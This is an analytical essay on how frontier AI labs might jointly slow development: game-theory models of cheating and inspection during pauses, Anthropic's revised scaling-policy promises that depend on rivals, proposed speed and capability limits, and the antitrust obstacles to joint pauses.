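In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because about four fifths of its progress at first comes from learning what the leader has done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. But both sides keep adding chips during a pause, so a follower that cheats after a year of honest pausing needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, even though neither side's models have improved.

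Suppose inspectors take ten months to discover a secret programme, and the leader can restart at once. If the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, inspectors find out two months before it catches up. If it starts a year into the pause, it has been ahead for more than a month by the time they find out. An inspection system that was good enough when the parties signed is now too slow, even though everyone complied for the first year.

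Gan also calculates how much inspection is needed to make cheating unattractive. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that goes unanswered 3.2. If the chance of catching cheating in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is no better than cooperating once *p* reaches 32%. This low figure is enough because a country loses much more if it is caught than it gains if it succeeds. But about two in three attempts would still succeed at that rate, so it would deter rational governments but offer little protection against reckless ones.

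At the start, inspectors can meet the 32% standard if they would find a secret programme in 31 months on average, but after two years they would have to find one in 15. In this example, neither country will pay for inspection that would find one in less than 18 months on average, so the agreement stops being worthwhile for both after 18.9 months. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement would last until at least month 31.8, and at twice the cost it could never start. If both sides committed to doing equal amounts of safety research, the agreement would be extended to 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more.

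The closer the two sides are, the less time the follower needs to catch up. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. By the same formula, if two labs were six weeks apart, with equal computing power and no learning from each other, the follower would need 5.6 weeks to catch up at the start of a joint pause and 2.8 weeks after a year. Periodic reports would be too slow for that, so inspectors would need to see large training runs as they happened.

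When rivals are exactly level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. If a slight lead were enough to win, no amount of inspection could deter cheating. Gan therefore also considers level rivals who need a large lead to gain a decisive advantage. If that lead takes as much progress as full-speed development would make in its first 12 months, an agreement can last for 12.4 months. With the same inspection costs, no agreement can start if six months' worth of progress is enough.

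For commercial labs today, a lead of a few weeks is rarely decisive, as both Anthropic's revenue and Gan's prize formula suggested. A lab that cheats therefore gains little before a close rival can punish it. This makes it easier for closely matched labs to hold back together, provided that they can detect an advance while it is still small. This would change if AI sped up research so much that a few weeks of hidden work gave one lab a lead the other could not recover from. That might happen late in the race, when holding back matters most.

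### More than two labs

Both games have two players. That fit the frontier in the summer of 2026, when only OpenAI and Anthropic were within weeks of each other, but it might not have fit for long even if they had paced. If both had slowed to half speed while a lab four months behind raced at their full speed, the third lab would have caught up after about eight months. From then on, pacing would have required its cooperation too.

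Fudenberg and Koh argue that any number of firms can stop together in the earlier game in *Racing to Ruin* if everyone sees every stop immediately. In that game, a firm that stops can never start again, and danger comes only from developing the technology further. The firms can all stop at the point where even a firm with no active rivals would prefer to. Each firm knows that the others will see it stop and will expect one another to stop too, and that the last firm left will have no reason to continue.

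This reasoning fails if firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. With two firms and slow enough detection, racing for ever becomes self-enforcing, since neither can stop and expect the other to notice in time. The reasoning can also fail if each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race for ever. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop will almost certainly do so.

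Better monitoring can even do harm at moderate levels of trust. If a lab will soon learn that its rival has stopped, it can wait for the rival to stop first, and when both wait, neither stops early. The problem disappears if detection becomes faster still. It also matters less if a lab can restart after a pause, because stopping first is then much less risky.

Trust is harder to establish among several labs. If a lab thinks each of four rivals is 90% likely to hold back, and that their decisions are independent, it should put the chance that all four will at only 66%. More competitors also make the condition for slowing down harder to meet in Gan's model, where the labs share a fixed total of danger. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the pressure that competition adds is greatest with three labs and then eases, but the total danger keeps rising up to at least five labs.

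On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because each lab can still choose its own pace and gains as much as before from speeding up. But Fudenberg and Koh's game suggests that labs might sustain a slower pace without a rule requiring it if the audits also revealed how fast each lab was advancing, and the labs knew this.

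### Unequal labs and uncertain danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms have the same top speed and earn the same profits from the same capability. A lab with many more chips than its rival has less to fear from retaliation, because it can win the race that follows. In Gan's example, unequal prospects shorten an agreement even if both sides' speeds stay the same. The agreement lasts 18.9 months if the leader would gain half of the control at stake in an open race, 10.8 months if it would gain 55%, and 2.9 months if it would gain 60%. The weaker side also expects a smaller share from cooperating, so it has more to gain from a successful secret advance.

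The firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it, but real labs know neither, and they disagree. Suppose one firm in the worked example believes the hazard is 4% and the other believes it is 2%. The confident firm values racing at 14.3 and pacing at 13.3, so it races whatever the other does. The worried firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down behind it, and its best response is to race as well. A two-percentage-point disagreement is enough to start a race that one firm thinks is a mistake. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore encourage restraint as much as better monitoring would.

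Greater danger can make an agreement easier or harder. It makes one easier in Fudenberg and Koh's game, because a firm that races past safety exposes itself to the disaster and is better off stopping. But when Gan replaces the illustrative risks in the inspection example with those of the scenario behind the model, an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than join it. Its threat to restart therefore deters nobody. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of joint safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the growing stock of chips has made inspection too expensive.

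The benefit of holding back together is just as uncertain. In Gan's calculations, a joint 24-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's programme, but only from 99% to 79% if it cannot.

The percentages in these games are not estimates for real companies. Fudenberg and Koh have to assume that firms discount the future faster than joint racing raises their profits, because otherwise racing without a disaster would have infinite value. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in one quarter, so a lab that expected such growth to last would not fit the model at any normal discount rate. Safety also advances at a fixed speed in their game, regardless of how the firms spend their money. Labs that moved researchers and chips to safety work during a pause could raise that speed, which would make it easier to keep holding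 back.

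## Promises to pause that depend on rivals

Several labs have said publicly when they would pause, and many of these statements now mention rivals. A promise that depends on rivals can fail even if the lab is sincere, because the lab may be unable to tell whether the condition holds, or the condition may never hold. For example, a lab that promises to pause only while it is well ahead may never have to pause if its rivals are only weeks behind.

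### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required the company to have matching safeguards in place once a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without such safeguards.

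Anthropic says it met the early levels of its safety policy alone and at reasonable cost, by putting protections against chemical and biological weapons in place. It had left the later levels largely undefined. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which contains no general pledge to pause.

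Anthropic gave three reasons. Its models had approached some thresholds without clearly passing them, which made a weak case for action by other companies or governments. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the safeguards required at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

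Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

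This goes further than the argument that waiting is futile, because it implies that waiting could make the world less safe. It is a reasonable objection to a long development pause, which the old pledge could have required, but a much weaker one to a short pause or a release delay. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

Critics asked whether Anthropic had broken a promise, and how much it had already gained from people who believed it. Defenders replied that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. The text did allow this, but many people would not expect a company to use that provision before any pause had become necessary.

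The change probably makes it harder for Anthropic to influence other companies. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, so that those companies adopt it too. Recruits will do this only for practices they expect to last. Rivals also know what happened to the old promise when they decide how far to trust Anthropic's newer ones.

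### The competitor clauses in version 3.4

The newer promises are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. They cover three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
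| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

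None of these promises requires a delay when a rival is close behind and has not shown that it is careful. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the omission is presumably deliberate. In such cases the company says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", which it added in April, in version 3.1, to make clear that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A rival cannot learn from either statement what would make Anthropic stop, or for how long.

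The first two promises depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic applies to a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the speed, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain.

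Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. In April it specified that the pace of progress had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. In July it decided that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Both changes may have improved the definition, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the changes also show that Anthropic controls the condition on its own promise. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the company's trust, and a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

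### The threshold in November 2026

In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a paragraph in the company's stock market filings. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that this particular model had probably not met the threshold.

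The first promise also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so one of its two conditions may now be met. The other, that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, almost certainly isn't. Later that month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed OpenAI's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold differs from Anthropic's, but after the announcement Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that OpenAI was far behind. Anthropic may therefore have reached the level of danger that the promise was written for without having to delay anything under it.

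Some of Anthropic's other duties don't depend on rivals. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must have at least one outside organisation review the full version. The company has also set itself goals at this level of capability, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for threats. It can do all of this without slowing development.

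At the end of November, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, which none of the three promises appears to have required. According to Parekh, its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. There was no sign that investors punished the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. A voluntary delay like this may do as much good as a promised one while it lasts, but rivals could not have planned around it because nothing in the policy indicated it was coming.

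### Four kinds of condition

Other labs' commitments also depend on rivals, though often in the opposite direction. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. The company wrote that some protections do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

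These commitments, and the pauses that lab leaders have said they would support, fall into four types.

| Promise | Who has made or proposed it | What the lab has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wait while ahead | Anthropic, first clause | When rivals will have an equal model |
| Match careful rivals | Anthropic, second clause | How well every close rival protects its models |
| Relax if a rival is careless | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Whether a rival has an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards |
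| Pause if all pause | The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, when asked in January 2026 | Whether every rival has really stopped |

### Waiting while ahead

A lab that promises to wait while ahead uses its lead for safety and stops waiting before the lead runs out. This makes a rule out of the argument that a lab loses nothing by a short delay. Because the lab never has to fall behind, it should be willing to keep the promise when the condition holds, but the condition may never hold.

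Anthropic doesn't define "soon". If it means within six months, no case in the release record would have qualified. When a model within one point on Epoch's index counts as equal, the longest any leader since early 2024 went unmatched is 130 days. If "soon" means within three months and a rival has to match the leader's full score, about half of the leaders would have qualified. But Anthropic would have needed clear evidence in advance, and release dates don't show what a rival has in development.

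Even when the condition holds, the wait may be short. Suppose a rival needs *L* weeks to reach Anthropic's level, and that *s* is the shortest lead Anthropic considers significant. If Anthropic stops development completely, its lead shrinks by a week every week, and the promise expires after

*L* − *s* weeks

If a lead must be at least eight weeks to count as significant (*s* = 8), Anthropic would wait at most five weeks with a 13-week lead and would not have to wait at all with a seven-week lead. A small disagreement about what counts as significant can therefore determine whether there is any delay. If Anthropic slowed to half speed instead of stopping, its lead would shrink half as fast, so the delay could last twice as long.

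Anthropic may also carry on if it doesn't know how close its rivals are, because its promise to wait applies only when it has clear evidence that they are *not* close. Under the opposite rule, it would wait unless it had clear evidence that a rival was close. That would be a stronger promise but a riskier one for the company, since a rival could keep it waiting by hiding its own progress.

The labs currently hide their progress, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's October assessment. Its rivals have as much reason for secrecy, and their secrecy deprives Anthropic of the evidence its promise requires. Anthropic has also admitted that it was late to recognise past acceleration even in its own research, where it had all the data, so it can't expect to recognise acceleration at OpenAI any sooner.

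Outsiders may be able to check such a promise only after the lead has gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and assessed the models Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July. Rivals have typically matched a leader in less time than that. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold of progress at twice the baseline rate. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the rate was 1.97 times the baseline. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. If a lab's duty to wait depends on such a narrow difference, the lab can nearly always find a reasonable case for carrying on.

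Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. Thirty days is soon enough to be useful when a lead lasts three months, but not when it lasts three weeks.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This promise is weak when labs are weeks apart, because several may pass such a test at the same time, and each can say that it is as close as the others.

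### Matching careful rivals

Close competition is better for promises to match careful rivals than for promises to pause. Anthropic would have to match a rival's protections only if the rival had a comparable model, and a rival that is well behind doesn't have one. Matching also threatens a lab's competitive position less than acting alone, because its rivals bear similar burdens.

The weakness of Anthropic's version is that it requires a delay only if *every* close competitor is careful. If five rivals have excellent safeguards and one doesn't, Anthropic doesn't have to delay. The word "soon" also matters, because it determines which labs count as close competitors. On Epoch's September scores, only one lab was within a month of Anthropic, but six were within about six months. General scores are only a rough guide to which labs will automate AI research, but the more labs that count, the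 less likely they are to all be able to show they are careful.

Defining "soon" as a longer period makes both of Anthropic's promises to delay harder to trigger, because more competitors count as close. The first promise doesn't apply if any competitor is close, and the second applies only if all the close competitors prove they are careful.

The condition is easier to observe than a rival's unreleased progress, because a careful lab has a reason to make its precautions public. Anthropic hopes that promises like this one will encourage other labs to "invest in legible demonstrations" of safety. Labs also have a competitive reason to do so, since a lab that proves its safeguards are better than Anthropic's may oblige Anthropic to delay until its own are as good. But Anthropic would have to delay only if all its other close rivals had done the same, which no single lab can arrange.

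A lab may also find it convenient not to look hard for evidence about its rivals' safeguards. Anthropic is bound only if it has strong evidence about them, and it decides how strong the evidence is. An independent body that compared all the labs' safeguards on the same tests would remove much of this discretion. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

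### Relaxing when rivals are careless

The condition for relaxing safeguards is easier to meet when labs are closely matched, because the more labs have similar models, the more likely it is that at least one has weaker protections. A public release is also easy to observe, and outside testers can often find out within days how well its safeguards work. Of the four types, this is therefore the most likely to take effect in a close race, and it makes labs less careful.

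Whether a lab can reasonably relax its commitments because of a rival depends on the danger. Strict safeguards against misuse achieve less when a rival is careless, but that does not justify tolerating faults in the lab's own system.

Relaxed safeguards at one lab could also lead other labs to relax theirs. Suppose labs A and B each block 90% of attempted misuse, and a newcomer with an equal model blocks 40%. A relaxes to 60% in response, and B, which now has two rivals with weaker safeguards, relaxes too. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective would stop safeguards from falling to the newcomer's 40%, but it would still allow large reductions. Its requirement to announce any adjustment is probably more useful, because a company that has to explain publicly why it is weakening its safeguards will want a good reason.

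Anthropic's own rules cover cases where it judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high but continues partly because its models add little to that risk. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the company's trust must both approve the risk report. These rules make it more awkward to use rivals as an excuse, but the company still makes the final decision.

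### Pausing if everyone pauses

A joint pause is easier to accept when the race is close. If every lab stops at once, each keeps its place, and a lab with a two-week lead loses little even if the pause wipes out that lead. No lab can draw customers away by improving its models while the others wait. This is probably why executives who reject pausing alone say they would join a general pause.

If two labs each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. They need a common starting point, such as a fixed date or an outside body's declaration that they have reached a danger threshold. Alternatively, one lab can pause first and resume if the others don't follow, as Irving suggests. Lifland proposes something similar for countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the effort is serious, and then try very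 hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

The length of the pause determines who has to take part, because labs outside it keep catching up. On the September scores, a six-week pause would have needed only Anthropic and OpenAI. A pause of more than four months would also have needed Google, and after about five months xAI and Alibaba would have caught up too. Google has since caught up, so even a short pause would now have to include it. A pause of several years would need nearly every serious developer in the world. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary.

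When rivals are close, a joint pause requires little sacrifice but is also fragile, because a lab that breaks it can soon catch up in secret. If a lab that is two weeks behind keeps working and the others find out only from a quarterly report 13 weeks later, it could by then be 11 weeks ahead. A lab that started a year behind would still be well behind after the same 13 weeks of secret work.

### Joint proposals in 2026

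In June Anthropic proposed a pause of this last type. It wanted several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Quartz (2026) reported that the company did not call for an immediate pause by one lab. A joint pause avoids the problem of each lab waiting for another to go first, at least if the conditions are precise enough for everyone to agree when they are met. Experience with Anthropic's own threshold suggests that conditions this precise would be difficult to write.

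Verification is the harder part. Anthropic said that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their ingredients have many other uses, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, responded that in nuclear diplomacy, bitter rivals still agreed to limit their weapons. That precedent is less reassuring about speed, because a lab might use a few weeks of hidden AI research to speed up its later research, whereas a few weeks of hidden missile production would not have taught a country to make missiles better.

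In July, employees of the leading AI labs petitioned the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", does not bind any company. Its main value may be as evidence that many of the people who would have to carry out a pause would support one. That support should also make a secret training run harder to staff and to hide.

September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no limit on speed, so it contains no promise to pause. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outside testers with the same kind of access as employees. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the organisations now doing this at Anthropic. If other labs gave the same organisations this access, evaluators could compare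 the labs' progress without passing one lab's secrets to another, and promises that depend on rivals would become much easier to check.

Rival labs would also have to agree on what to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. How a lab divides its computing power is probably the most useful measure for verifying a pause, because a lab that has stopped training more capable models should be using its computers for something else. Anthropic has published its own figures, but they can't show whether its rivals have stopped.

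### Speed limits and capability limits

On 30 November both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to slow down. Amodei called for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. His speed limit would make a lab wait before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

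Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the critical level of capability. Six delays of 14 days total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The real slowdown would be smaller in both cases because researchers could keep using the previous model. The gap still roughly measures how much more delay Amodei thinks labs can accept when the law binds their rivals too.

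CyberScoop describes two methods of pacing that Amodei would accept. One is to limit the computing power that labs use for AI research. The other, which he prefers, is to block the training or release of new models until the lab has developed matching safeguards, because this would give labs a reason to build safer technology. That incentive should be strongest in a close race. If two labs are two weeks apart and both must wait for approval, the one behind can draw level or take the lead by finishing its safety work two weeks sooner. But the same incentive would tempt labs to rush the safety work, so the method depends heavily on who judges that work. Amodei suggests giving this job to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

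OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting capability instead of speed. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time. A lab would need to know only whether its own model had reached the limit, not what its rivals were planning, which removes the main weakness of promises to wait while ahead.

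A capability limit also narrows the gap between labs, because the leader reaches it first and waits while the others catch up. A lab that is two weeks ahead can lose at most two weeks of lead this way, far less than a lab with a year's lead could lose. The leading labs should therefore find such a limit easier to accept now than if one of them gained a large lead.

But a limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

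perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. An auditor could measure perplexity quickly on text that no lab had seen, without designing new tasks for every generation of models.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at long projects without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab at the limit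 could keep improving its model in the ways that worry people most while its perplexity stayed the same. A combination of several measures would be harder to evade, but labs would have to agree on how to weigh them, and each would have reason to favour the measure on which its own models looked weakest.

Still, the exchange was an improvement on the competitor clauses, because within a week one lab had proposed a measure and another had published its own figures for that measure. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

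Some critics doubt that companies can pursue both safety and the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, and that this draws other labs into both races. Amodei concedes that a company can raise standards without being first, though he thinks it has less influence. If so, Anthropic could promise to accept second place for a while, but its competitor clauses include no such promise.

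### Antitrust law

A joint pause between companies may also be illegal. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could easily qualify. A company that slows down on its own is much safer legally. So are companies that watch each other and happen to behave alike, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone doesn't show an agreement.

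An antitrust lawyer can see a public promise to pause if others do as an invitation to collude, even though a safety researcher would see it as a sensible way to build trust. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers consider the company leaders' public support for slowing down to be an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Public statements that each company made for its own reasons may well not amount to an unlawful agreement. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague, which makes the promises less useful to rivals.

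Good intentions are not a reliable defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous, cheaply designed buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that defended a joint pause by arguing that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a fairly similar case. They would have a better chance of defending an agreement on common safety standards that let each company decide how fast to meet them.

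Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman has said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the experts whose answers the US Chamber of Commerce published in *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for labs to share test results or admit the same evaluators, but it would give them less protection if they agreed to stop training for six months.

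Companies have much more legal freedom to ask for regulation together. Under a doctrine from a 1961 Supreme Court case about railways and lorry firms, competitors may jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The labs can therefore campaign together for a compulsory pause that they might not be allowed to arrange among themselves. If Congress required one, they would no longer need promises from each other, though it would not bind foreign labs.
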